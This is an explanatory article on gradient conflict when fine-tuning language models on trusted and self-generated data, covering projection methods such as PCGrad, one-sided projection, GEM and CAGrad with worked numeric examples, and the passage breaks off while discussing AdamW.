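# Conflicting gradients when fine-tuning on self-generated and trusted data

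## What are conflicting gradients, and why do mixed data sources produce them?

Two training objectives have conflicting gradients when a small change to the model that improves one makes the other worse. This can happen in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, and in fine-tuning, the further training that makes a general language model better at mathematics, programming or assisting users. Checked data for fine-tuning is scarce and costly, so developers often supplement it with data that a model wrote or graded itself. Both sources then change the same parameters in the same run, so training on one can partly undo the effect of training on the other.

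### Losses, gradients and steps

A language model contains a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. One common loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens in the examples.

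The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone increases. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. One gradient step replaces the parameters θ with θ − ηa, where a is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small positive number.

To compute the inner product of two gradients, written ⟨a, b⟩, we multiply them entry by entry and add the results. For a model with two parameters and gradients a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 2), the inner product is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −2. The length of a gradient, ‖a‖, is the square root of its inner product with itself, which gives 2 for a and √5 for b. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles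 and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In this example it is about −0.45, an angle of roughly 117 degrees.

The inner product predicts how a step changes the loss. If training subtracts η times some direction d, the loss whose gradient is a falls by about η⟨a, d⟩. This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear over the step, so it becomes more accurate as η shrinks. Subtracting ηa lowers that loss by about 4η, because ‖a‖² = 4. Subtracting ηb raises it by about 2η, because ⟨a, b⟩ = −2. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine, which has the same sign as the inner product, is negative. From here on, a is the gradient that a method protects and b is the gradient that it may alter.

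### The mixtures in use

The simplest mixture combines checked examples with synthetic ones. In *Generating Synthetic Datasets for Few-shot Prompt Tuning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2024) had 16 real labelled examples per class for tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used one language model to write many more examples and trained a second model on both sets. They warn that gradients from the synthetic data can dominate training if the two sets are simply pooled, so they pair every synthetic batch with a real one. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem for longer interactions, where synthetic records from simulators or other language models vary widely in quality and uniform training fits the poor ones as strongly as the good ones.

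A different mixture arises when only some problems in a training set have a known answer. In *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes several answers to each maths problem. On a labelled problem, an answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the reference and 0 otherwise. On an unlabelled problem, the most frequent result among the model's own answers replaces the reference. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes that developers also use the model's certainty, or the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how widely they spread), in place of a known answer. All of these substitutes can reinforce the model's errors. When the majority is wrong, for example, training rewards the wrong result and makes it more common in the model's later answers.

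Labelled problems should hold that loop in check, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with an entropy-based reward to 1,000 labelled ones improved accuracy by only 0.6%. Opposing gradients could explain the small gain, but so could guesses that carried no information.

Most recent work on gradient conflict studies training that combines verifiable rewards with self-distillation. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether an answer is correct and whether a piece of code compiles.

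- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method, which means that it makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and every token in an answer shares that answer's score.
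- **Self-distillation** trains a model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a reference solution or an error message. The model answers from the question alone. The copy, or self-teacher, then goes through the same answer with the extra information in view, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

Kara and Ersoy (2026) explain in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that self-distillation acts like GRPO with a separate score for each token. The score is the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the model's. If the model gave a token a probability of 50% and the self-teacher gave it 10%, the score is about −1.6, so training discourages that token.

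Combining rewards with self-distillation is attractive because self-distillation gives feedback on every token, while a reward gives only one number for a long answer. GRPO also gets no signal from rewards when every answer in the group earns the same one. But the reward is reliable, whereas nobody has checked the feedback from self-distillation. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the combination in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many actions, and uses a self-teacher that sees written advice on useful skills.

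### Trust in the text, the label or the reward

For most of these mixtures, it would be a mistake to separate trusted from untrusted data by whether a human or a model wrote it. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for reward training with few labels, distinguishes semi-supervised, label-free and noisy-label training mainly by how available and how reliable the supervision is.

A model that learns by imitating worked solutions is trained to reproduce their text, so any check has to cover that text. In TRAPO, the model writes the answers to both labelled and unlabelled problems, and the trusted data differs from the rest only in having labels.

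Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, isolate the reward even more cleanly. They score one set of a model's answers to maths problems twice, once against the reference answers and once against the majority vote. Because the answers are the same, their individual gradients are too, and changing the reward changes only the weight each gradient gets in the update. The two updates differ only because of problems where the majority is wrong.

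When an exact check has scored a self-generated answer, the reward is trusted, and the gradient from that answer can be the one worth protecting. This is usually the case when developers combine GRPO with self-distillation, where the model writes all the text in the batch but the GRPO gradient is still the trusted one. That trust covers only what was checked, and a check on the final answer does not examine the reasoning before it.

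Self-distillation can present the opposite case. The self-teacher may have a fully verified solution in its context, but the probabilities it gives to the tokens of some other answer are still a model's estimates, so the training target is unverified.

### Why the two sources pull apart

Gradients from two data sources can conflict even when neither source is bad, as long as their losses are lowest in different places. Take a model with a single parameter w, where the loss on checked data is (w − 3)²/2 and the loss on synthetic data is (w − 1)²/2. Starting from w = 0, training on either source increases w, so the two sources help each other. Once w passes 1, the synthetic gradient changes sign, and the two gradients conflict everywhere between 1 and 3. If a share p of the data is synthetic, training settles at w = 3 − 2p. With equal shares it settles at 2, and adding more data in the same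 proportion does not bring it closer to 3.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives a many-parameter version of this result for gradient steps on random samples. Its upper bound on the error contains a drift term, which grows with the square of the synthetic share and with the mismatch between the real and synthetic targets. As the amount of data grows with the synthetic share held fixed, every other term vanishes under the paper's conditions, but the drift term remains. Language models are very different from linear regression, so the result is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how a language model will behave.

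In general, gradient conflict depends on systematic differences between the sources. Wilson and colleagues likewise argue that wrong labels largely cancel over a large batch when their errors are specific to single problems and push the gradient in unrelated directions, but errors that push it in a common direction add up, whatever the batch size. A source can therefore contain many mistakes and still produce an update that agrees with the one from trusted data.

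In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which self-distillation would not conflict with the reward gradient. They consider a single prompt with a right-or-wrong reward and an ideal teacher, which takes the model's current distribution over answers, multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor above 1, and rescales the distribution to sum to 1. They prove that distilling towards this teacher moves the parameters in exactly the direction of the reward gradient. On that account, a conflict on the same prompt means that the actual self-teacher reweights answers according to something other than correctness.

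The teacher may also prefer a particular style, formatting or level of verbosity. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), who distil from a separate, stronger teacher in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, list these among the differences that need not raise the reward. Kara and Ersoy found something similar in a self-teacher that had read a reference solution. It gave negative scores to the tokens throughout an entirely correct answer, apparently because the reference took a different route and used different wording. GRPO would have raised the probability of every one of those tokens if the group also contained wrong answers, so the two signals would push the same tokens in opposite directions because of a difference in phrasing.

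Such a signal isn't necessarily harmful. In the same paper, self-distillation from the reference solution reached 30.6% average accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with 19.7% for GRPO, though the test had only 30 problems.

### What a weighted sum does to a conflict

The usual way to train on two losses is to add them, with a mixing weight λ on one. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, adds its distillation loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the loss from the task reward. If the protected loss has gradient a and the other has gradient b, the weighted sum has gradient a + λb. The first-order rule then gives the fall in the protected loss:

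fall ≈ η(‖a‖² + λ⟨a, b⟩)

Yu and colleagues start from this expression in *CORD*. The term ‖a‖² is the effect of the protected gradient alone. The other term is the contribution of b, which is negative when the gradients conflict.

With a = (2, 0), b = (−1, 2) and λ = 1, the sum is (1, 2). Its inner product with a is 2, compared with 4 for a alone, so the protected loss falls half as fast. This reduction varies with the weight. The last two columns show how fast each loss falls, omitting the factor η. A negative value means the loss rises.

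| λ | a + λb | Fall in protected loss | Fall in other loss (before weighting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| 0.25 | (1.75, 0.5) | 3.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | (−1, 6) | −2 | 13 |

For any positive λ, the combined step makes 2λ less progress on the protected loss than a step on that loss alone. Lowering λ shrinks this deficit, but below λ = 0.4 the step raises the other loss, so training on that source makes the model worse at it for the moment. Above λ = 2, the step raises the protected loss.

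Between 0.4 and 2, both losses fall despite the conflict, so a negative cosine is not in itself a sign of failure. Yu and colleagues (2020) state that averaging the gradients still descends the combined loss. They hypothesize that conflict does real damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply along the step. Under sharp curvature, the first-order estimate overstates the gain on the dominant loss and understates the harm to the weaker one. The difference in size is a concern for mixed data because Guo and colleagues warn that synthetic gradients can dominate those from a handful of real examples.

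Lowering the mixing weight λ also sacrifices useful learning from the second source. Only the first entry of b, the −1, opposes a. The second entry, the 2, is at right angles to a and does not affect the protected loss to first order. A smaller λ shrinks both entries, whereas gradient projection, in its simplest form, removes the −1 and keeps the 2. Conflicts are frequent enough to make projection worth trying. For *CORD*, Yu and colleagues examined gradient records in one log from a simulated shopping task and found that 48.2% had a negative cosine. It remains to be settled what removing the opposing part guarantees about the protected loss, and whether that guarantee keeps a model at its verified targets (the behaviour that the trusted data or the checked reward defines as correct) over thousands of steps.

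## How does gradient projection remove a conflict?

Gradient projection replaces the candidate gradient b with a nearby vector b′ that does not oppose the protected gradient a. Each training step then uses a + b′ instead of a + b. The correction takes one line of arithmetic, and methods differ mostly in which gradient they correct and when.

### The smallest change to b

The replacement has to satisfy one condition, ⟨a, b′⟩ ≥ 0, so that adding it does not raise the protected loss to first order. Plenty of vectors satisfy it, including the zero vector, which would throw away everything the second source has to teach. One-sided projection therefore picks the vector closest to b:

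minimize ‖z − b‖² over all z with ⟨a, z⟩ ≥ 0

To solve this, split b into a part along a and a part at right angles to it. The part along a is ta, where t = ⟨a, b⟩/‖a‖², and the remainder is r = b − ta. Any other vector z splits in the same way, into sa + q, with q at right angles to a. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between z and b is

(s − t)²‖a‖² + ‖q − r‖²

The condition restricts only s, because ⟨a, z⟩ = s‖a‖², so the best choice of q is always r. If t is zero or positive, the best s is t itself and b stays as it was. If t is negative, the closest permitted s is 0, and only r remains. This gives the projection formula:

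b′ = b − (⟨a, b⟩/‖a‖²) a if ⟨a, b⟩ < 0, and b′ = b otherwise

In *CORD*, Yu and colleagues reach the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and show that no other vector is equally close.

In the running example, a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 2), so t = −0.5 and b′ = (−1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 2). The update is a + b′ = (2, 2). Its inner product with a is 4, the same as for a alone and twice that of the plain sum. But the second source's loss falls at a rate of 2 instead of 3, and in a sharper conflict it can rise.

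On any single step, projection amounts to giving the protected loss more weight. In this example, b′ is b + 0.5a, so the whole update is 1.5a + b. This has the same direction as a weighted sum with λ = 2/3 but is 1.5 times as long. Unlike a fixed λ, the extra weight depends on how strongly the gradients conflict in that batch, and it disappears when they agree.

### One training step

The full procedure in *CORD*, for projection only on conflict, runs as follows:

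1. Draw a mini-batch, which is the set of examples that go into one update. Compute the gradient of each loss over the whole of it and keep the two gradients apart.
2. Multiply the gradient of the second loss by the mixing weight λ.
3. Choose which gradient to protect and call it a. Call the other one b.
4. Compute ⟨a, b⟩ and ‖a‖². If several processors each hold a piece of the gradients, add up their partial results.
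5. If ‖a‖² is above zero and ⟨a, b⟩ is negative, replace b with b′. Otherwise keep b.
6. Pass the sum to the optimizer, the routine that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters.

Step 5 leaves b unchanged when a is zero, because there is no direction to protect. GRPO comes close to this when all rewards within each group in the mini-batch are equal, since only regularization terms then remain in a. In that case, the learned signal moves the model without a reward gradient to constrain it.

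The choice in step 3 of which gradient to protect matters because λ affects the two options differently. Suppose the learned signal has a weight of λ = 0.01, so its gradient is (−0.01, 0.02). If we protect the trusted gradient, projection changes the learned gradient to (0, 0.02), a tiny correction. If we protect the learned gradient, projection changes the trusted gradient from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0.8). Yu and colleagues show that the size of this second correction does not depend on λ, because the formula uses only the direction of the protected gradient, not its length. In the example, a source with a weight of 1% would reduce progress on the trusted loss by about a fifth.

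### Why the whole mini-batch has to come first

A mini-batch for a language model rarely fits into memory, so training software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients. For a plain sum of losses, this gives the same result as computing the gradient on the whole mini-batch. Projection is nonlinear, so projecting the gradients of each micro-batch before adding them usually gives a different update than projecting the gradients of the whole mini-batch.

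Checking each micro-batch separately can miss a conflict between the gradients averaged over the mini-batch, which are the ones the step uses. Suppose a mini-batch has two micro-batches with equal weight. The protected gradient is (4, 0) in the first and (0, 2) in the second, while the candidate gradient is (0, 2) in the first and (−2, 0) in the second. The two gradients are at right angles in each micro-batch, so neither check shows a conflict. But their averages, (2, 1) and (−1, 1), conflict because their inner product is −1. Projection on each micro-batch can also remove chance disagreements that would have cancelled in the average.

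The weights in the average must also be chosen beforehand. Averaging over all tokens gives long answers more influence than averaging over whole episodes does. Yu and colleagues point out that switching between such rules changes the gradients, and therefore what projection protects.

### Why PCGrad does not treat trusted data as trusted

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the method that Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed for multi-task learning. When two gradients conflict, it corrects both. It computes b′ as above, and it also removes from a the part that opposes b:

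a′ = a − (⟨a, b⟩/‖b‖²) b

In the example, ‖b‖² is 5, so a′ = (2, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (1.6, 0.8). The update is a′ + b′ = (1.6, 2.8), and its inner product with a is 3.2. That is better than the plain sum's 2 and worse than the 4 from one-sided projection. (Some descriptions average the two corrected gradients instead of adding them, which halves the step without changing its direction.)

Both corrections must use the original gradients, as specified in *MCPDisCo* (2026), a method for tuning tool-using agents. If a program replaced a with a′ before correcting b, it would leave b unchanged, because a′ is already at right angles to b and no longer conflicts with it. The update would be a′ + b = (0.6, 2.8), the same as one-sided projection that protects the wrong gradient, b. Progress on the trusted loss would drop to 1.2.

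PCGrad leaves each loss with the same fraction of the progress it would make alone. The fraction is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. Here the squared cosine is 0.2, so progress on the trusted loss falls from 4 to 3.2 and progress on the other loss falls from 5 to 4. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the fraction is zero and the model stops updating, whereas one-sided projection would still apply *a* in full. Yu and colleagues (2020) consider exact opposition unlikely with noisy mini-batches.

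Under PCGrad, the loss with the longer gradient makes more progress. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which studies neural networks for physics problems, shows that the ratio of the two losses' progress depends on the square of the ratio of their gradients' lengths. A loss whose gradient is three times as long makes nine times the progress. The paper proposes rescaling the corrected gradients to equal length before adding them, which makes the dependence linear. Neither method takes into account whether anyone has checked the data.

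Equal treatment makes sense when the losses have equal standing, as when one robot learns several skills, but it is a poor fit for a mixture of trusted and self-generated data. PCGrad's formula doesn't distinguish the trusted gradient a from the self-generated gradient b, so exchanging them would leave the update unchanged. The correction also adds 0.4b to a. The second entry of a was originally 0, meaning that a small change to that parameter would not affect the trusted loss to first order. After the correction the entry is 0.8, all of it from the self-generated data.

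This is a bigger problem when the learned signal has a small weight, because the correction to a does not shrink with λ, just as in one-sided projection with the learned gradient protected. The plain sum a + λb makes progress of 4 − 2λ on the trusted loss, while PCGrad makes 3.2 for any positive λ, so PCGrad makes less progress than the plain sum when λ is below 0.4. In general, this happens whenever λb is shorter than ‖a‖ times the absolute value of the cosine between a and b. Weights this small are realistic. In some runs that Yu and colleagues logged for *CORD*, the weighted distillation gradient was typically about 1% as long as the reward gradient. Less progress on one step need not produce a worse model, though, and in one of their comparisons PCGrad had the highest success rate at the smallest weight.

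*Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also makes a case for one-sided projection, in training detectors of synthetic speech. At each step, the researchers divide the training sources into two groups, one for ordinary learning and one that simulates unfamiliar recordings. They leave the gradient from ordinary learning unchanged and project only the other, because they reason that projecting both could weaken the main training signal. Their best detector made fewer errors than an earlier one that used PCGrad with the same architecture, but their training objectives also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one-sided projection.

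### When to project, and against what

The gate is the rule that decides when to apply projection. All the calculations so far use a conflict-only gate, which leaves b unchanged when the gradients agree. An "always" gate projects b at every step, so b′ stays at right angles to a.

The two gates differ when the second source is helping. If b were (1, 2), it would agree with a = (2, 0). A conflict-only gate would keep b, for an update of (3, 2) and protected progress of 6. An always gate would reduce b to (0, 2), for an update of (2, 2) and protected progress of 4. The always gate removes this help so that only the trusted gradient determines how far the model moves along a. The learned signal can then move the model only in directions that leave the trusted loss unchanged to first order.

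Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, derive the always gate from a strict ordering of goals. They want the lowest auxiliary loss among all the models that minimize the main loss. Their method, Bloop, removes the part of the auxiliary gradient parallel to the main gradient and adds the rest to the main gradient. This suits a learned signal meant for choosing between models that do equally well on trusted data. If trusted data is scarce and the learned signal is supposed to help the model reach the verified target, the always gate removes the part of the signal that would help.

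Bloop also replaces the reference direction with a moving average of recent main gradients, because a single mini-batch gives only a noisy estimate of the main gradient. Qin and colleagues also use a moving average, and they project only when the gradients conflict. At each step, their reference becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the current protected gradient. If the true gradient stayed fixed and the noise at each step were independent, averaging would reduce the noise variance to 1/199 of its original value. The averaged reference gave lower error rates than the current gradient in all six of their main comparisons, which covered two detectors and three test sets.

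The averaged gradient is used only to detect and remove conflict, and the update still contains the current a. So b′ no longer opposes the average but may still oppose the gradient of the current batch. The average also lags when the true gradient changes direction.

### How much to remove

Partial projection removes a chosen fraction ω of the opposing part:

b′ = b − ω(⟨a, b⟩/‖a‖²) a, with ω between 0 and 1

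Setting ω = 0 leaves b unchanged, and ω = 1 applies the full projection. With ω = 0.5 in the example, b′ is (−0.5, 2), the update is (1.5, 2) and protected progress is 3.

*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a method called DiGraP, to stop fine-tuning from making a model brittle on unfamiliar data. The protected objective is half the squared distance between the current parameters θ and the pre-trained parameters θ₀, so it involves no data, and its gradient a is θ − θ₀. The task gradient is the candidate. DiGraP applies only the corrected task gradient and does not add a, so it can slow the model's drift from θ₀ but does not pull the model back.

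Huang and colleagues do not project fully from the start because the parameters have barely moved early in fine-tuning, and blocking further movement would prevent the model from learning the task. They give each layer its own ω, start it at 0 and adjust it during training using the derivative of the task loss with respect to ω. On a test with questions about images, the learned ω gave 61.2% average accuracy on image styles absent from fine-tuning, compared with 60.1% to 60.8% for three fixed values. The gain is small. The adjustment rule would also need care in a mixture with trusted data, where the candidate gradient comes from the task loss. Copying the rule directly would make the strength of the trusted loss's protection depend on the unverified loss.

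Another possible variant would choose at random which gradient to alter. PCGrad randomizes only the order in which it corrects each gradient against the others. With three or more tasks, this order matters because a later correction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. With two tasks, there is only one order, and PCGrad always alters both gradients.

Suppose a method flipped a fair coin at each conflict and altered only the chosen gradient. In the example, the update would be (2, 2) half the time and (0.6, 2.8) the other half. The average, (1.3, 2.4), is exactly halfway between the plain sum and PCGrad's update, and the same is true for any pair of conflicting gradients. For trusted data, this method has the same defect as PCGrad because it ignores which source has been checked.

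The table gives the results for a = (2, 0), b = (−1, 2) and λ = 1, again omitting the learning rate.

| Method | Update | Fall in trusted loss | Fall in other loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| One-sided, trusted gradient protected | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| One-sided, other gradient protected | (0.6, 2.8) | 1.2 | 5 |
| PCGrad | (1.6, 2.8) | 3.2 | 4 |
| Partial, ω = 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | 3 | 2.5 |
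| Coin flip, on average | (1.3, 2.4) | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The updates have different lengths, which accounts for part of each difference in loss. For example, PCGrad does better than the plain sum on both losses, but its step is about 44% longer.

### Whole model or layer by layer

A neural network stores its parameters in blocks, such as the weight matrices of its layers. Projection can treat the gradients for all blocks as one long vector and test for conflict with a single inner product, or it can test and correct each block separately.

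Suppose a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 3), and each entry is a separate layer. Over the whole model, the inner product is −2 + 3 = 1, so there is no conflict and the update is (1, 4). When each layer is checked separately, only the first entries conflict, so projection sets the −1 to 0 and the update becomes (2, 4). Progress on the protected loss rises from 6 to 8, while progress on the other loss falls from 11 to 10.

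Layer-wise projection is therefore the stricter rule. If no layer's inner product is negative, the total cannot be negative, but the total can be non-negative even when some layers' inner products are negative. Layer-wise projection removes the parts of b that harm the protected loss in one layer even when b helps more in others. Whole-model projection has a different weakness, because its correction is a multiple of a and so changes every layer where a is not zero, including layers where the two gradients already agreed.

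Qin and colleagues found that conflicts were unevenly spread over the roughly 572 blocks of their detector. In the upper layers of its speech encoder, the gradients conflicted on more than 60% of steps throughout training. Even so, layer-wise projection was not reliably better than whole-model projection. With the averaged reference, layer-wise projection had the lower error rate on two of three test sets for one detector, but whole-model projection had the lower error rate on all three for the other.

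### Where the methods came from

The projection formula comes from continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which keeps a small store of examples from every past task. At each step on a new task, GEM uses the stored examples to compute one gradient per past task. It then projects the new task's gradient to the closest vector that has a non-negative inner product with every past-task gradient.

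With several constraints, applying the simple formula to each in turn can fail. Suppose the past gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the new one is (−1, −2, 1). Projecting against (1, 0, 0) gives (0, −2, 1), and then projecting against (−1, 1, 0) gives (−1, −1, 1), which conflicts with (1, 0, 0) again. GEM instead handles all the constraints together as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, which here gives (0, 0, 1).

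The solution always equals the new gradient plus a non-negative multiple of each past gradient, so GEM only has to find those multiples. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, which had 20 tasks, this reduced the number of unknowns from 1,109,240, one per parameter, to at most 20.

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with a single one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the stored examples of all past tasks and computes one gradient from it, so the solution is the one-sided formula above. GEM constrains the loss on each past task separately, and may block a step that would have lowered the average loss. A-GEM allows such a step because it constrains only the average, so one task may get worse while others improve. The same trade-off arises with several kinds of trusted data. If a single protected gradient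 pools checked maths answers with code that passed its tests, the learned signal can still make the model worse at one of the two.

GEM and A-GEM apply only the corrected new gradient. They use the gradients from stored past examples only to constrain that update. When a model is fine-tuned on a mixture, the update also includes the trusted-data gradient a, because the model is still learning from the trusted data.

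Orthogonal gradient descent is an early form of the always gate. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) aims to keep the model's predictions on old tasks unchanged, so it protects the gradients of the model's outputs instead of the gradients of its losses. With 100 examples and 10 output classes, there can be 1,000 directions to protect. *ONG* (2025) describes the algorithm as subtracting the new gradient's projection onto every stored direction at each training step, then adding new directions to the store after each task. Because the old data is no longer available, the stored directions can't be recomputed and gradually go out of date as the parameters change.

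PCGrad took projection into multi-task learning in 2020. There, the tasks are all present at once and none has priority, which explains its symmetry. A year later, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad, which searches for a good update near the average gradient g₀:

maximize over d the smallest ⟨gᵢ, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

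Here gᵢ is the gradient of task i, so ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ is the rate at which that task's loss falls under the update d. The constant c limits how far d may differ from the average gradient. When c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average loss. Like GEM, CAGrad solves an equivalent small problem with one unknown per task.

In the running example, g₀ is (0.5, 1), which lowers the two losses at rates of 1 and 1.5. With c = 0.5, CAGrad's update is about (0.92, 1.37), and both rates are about 1.83. CAGrad helps whichever loss is falling more slowly, whether or not its data is verified. Liu and colleagues note that g₀ could be the gradient of another objective the user picks, though they did not explore this. If g₀ were the trusted gradient and c less than 1, the update would keep at least a fraction 1 − c of the trusted loss's first-order progress.

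### Computing cost

Projection needs the gradients a and b separately because their inner product cannot be recovered from their sum. Ordinary training produces only the sum, since it adds the losses and runs one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, on the total. When both losses score the same text, as in GRPO with self-distillation, they can share the forward pass that computes the model's predictions, but each needs its own backward pass. When the losses use different examples, ordinary training already has to process both sets, so keeping the gradients separate adds little computation.

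Yu and colleagues timed the shared-text case on a model with 3 billion parameters, spread over eight GPUs. Updating the model took 1.78 times as long as with a plain sum. But updates take up only about a quarter of a training iteration, and most of the rest is spent generating answers, acting in the simulated environment and scoring the results. By combining separate timings, rather than timing a complete training run, they estimate that a whole iteration takes about 1.2 times as long.

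Gradient projection needs extra memory mostly to store one more gradient, which has one number per trained parameter. For 3 billion parameters at four bytes each, that is 12 gigabytes, which can be divided among the GPUs. A moving-average reference adds another vector of the same size. Methods such as LoRA shrink all of these vectors because they train only a small set of added parameters. Layer-wise projection needs no further passes.

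Protecting more tasks takes more computation or memory. GEM needs a gradient for every past task at every step, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identify as its bottleneck. On a digit-recognition benchmark with 20 tasks, it took 135 seconds to train, compared with 11 for a single network without protection. CAGrad also needs a backward pass for each task, but it can use a random subset. The main problem for orthogonal gradient descent is storage. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that its memory use grows with the number of stored directions times the number of parameters. For a model with 3 billion parameters, storing 1,000 directions at two bytes per number would take 6 terabytes.

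## What does projection guarantee about the trusted loss?

With a small enough plain gradient step, one-sided projection lowers the trusted loss at least as fast as training on the trusted batch alone at the same learning rate. But real training uses a fixed step size, passes the gradient through an optimizer, and estimates the trusted gradient from a sample, and any of these can break this guarantee.

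### The first-order guarantee

Write g for the combined update a + b′, where b′ is the candidate gradient after projection. When the gradients conflict, projection leaves b′ at right angles to a, so

⟨a, g⟩ = ⟨a, a⟩ + ⟨a, b′⟩ = ‖a‖² + 0 = ‖a‖²

To first order in η, a step from θ to θ − ηg lowers the trusted loss by η⟨a, g⟩. When the gradients conflict, projection makes this first-order decrease η‖a‖², the same as for a step on a alone. When they agree, the conflict-only gate leaves b unchanged and the decrease is η(‖a‖² + ⟨a, b⟩), which is at least as large. The always gate projects b in both cases, so the decrease is η‖a‖² either way. Yu and colleagues prove this in *CORD* for whichever loss the user chooses to protect.

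The second source gets no such promise. Its loss falls at the rate

⟨b, g⟩ = ⟨a, b⟩ + ‖b′‖²

and the first term is negative in a conflict. For a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 2), the rate is −2 + 4 = 2, so both losses fall. For b = (−3, 1), projection leaves (0, 1) and the rate is −6 + 1 = −5, so the second loss rises. It would have risen slightly faster, at a rate of 6, if the model had trained on a alone.

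A small mixing weight makes such a rise more likely. With weight λ in the first example, the second loss (before weighting) falls at a rate of −2 + 4λ, so it falls only when λ is above 0.5. For the plain sum the threshold was 0.4. In the *CORD* runs where the weighted distillation gradient was about 1% as long as the reward gradient, a plain gradient step would raise the distillation loss whenever the cosine was below about −0.01, with or without projection. At that weight, removing the conflict does not mean the model improves on both signals at once.

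### Steps of finite size

The first-order estimate assumes that the trusted gradient stays the same along the whole step, but on a curved loss surface it changes as the parameters move. Let L be a bound on that curvature, meaning that the trusted gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Adding up the largest possible errors along the step gives

change in trusted loss ≤ −η⟨a, g⟩ + (L/2)η²‖g‖²

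The first term grows in proportion to the learning rate and the second with its square, so the second wins if η is large enough. The loss is certain to fall when

η < 2⟨a, g⟩ / (L‖g‖²)

For a = (2, 0), g = (2, 2) and L = 10, the learning rate limit is 2 × 4 / (10 × 8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 for a step on a alone. Projection keeps the first-order progress but halves the range of learning rates guaranteed to be safe, because g is longer than a.

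For example, the loss F(x, y) = 2x + 5x² + 5y² has exactly this curvature, and its gradient at the origin is (2, 0). With η = 0.15, a step from the origin using a alone lowers F by 0.15, while the projected step raises it by 0.3. A step using the plain sum, (1, 2), raises it by about 0.26, so at this learning rate projection does slightly worse than no projection.

On a conflict, the limit can also be written as

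(2/L) × ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b′‖²)

If b′ is ten times as long as a, the learning-rate limit is 101 times smaller than for a alone. A self-generated gradient can therefore raise the trusted loss through curvature even when it is orthogonal to the trusted gradient. The problem gets worse as the model approaches a minimum of the trusted loss, because a shrinks there and b′ may not. A learning rate that was safe early in training can then exceed the limit, which is one way a model can drift from its verified targets over many steps.

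Capping the length of b′ at c‖a‖, for some constant c, would keep the limit from dropping below 2/(L(1 + c²)) when the gradients conflict. With c = 0.5, the update in the example becomes (2, 1) and the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.16.

The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is less useful for choosing a learning rate. Yu and colleagues do not estimate L for their models, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger step may still lower the loss. The GRPO loss also has kinks, where the gradient jumps because the loss stops rewarding changes in a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. The bound may not hold for a step that crosses one.

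### How the optimizer can undo the guarantee

Language-model training commonly passes the combined gradient to an optimizer, AdamW, instead of subtracting it directly from the parameters. AdamW replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients (momentum), divides each coordinate by a measure of its recent size (adaptive scaling) and shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero (weight decay). Projection controls the angle between a and g, but the parameters move in the direction AdamW outputs.

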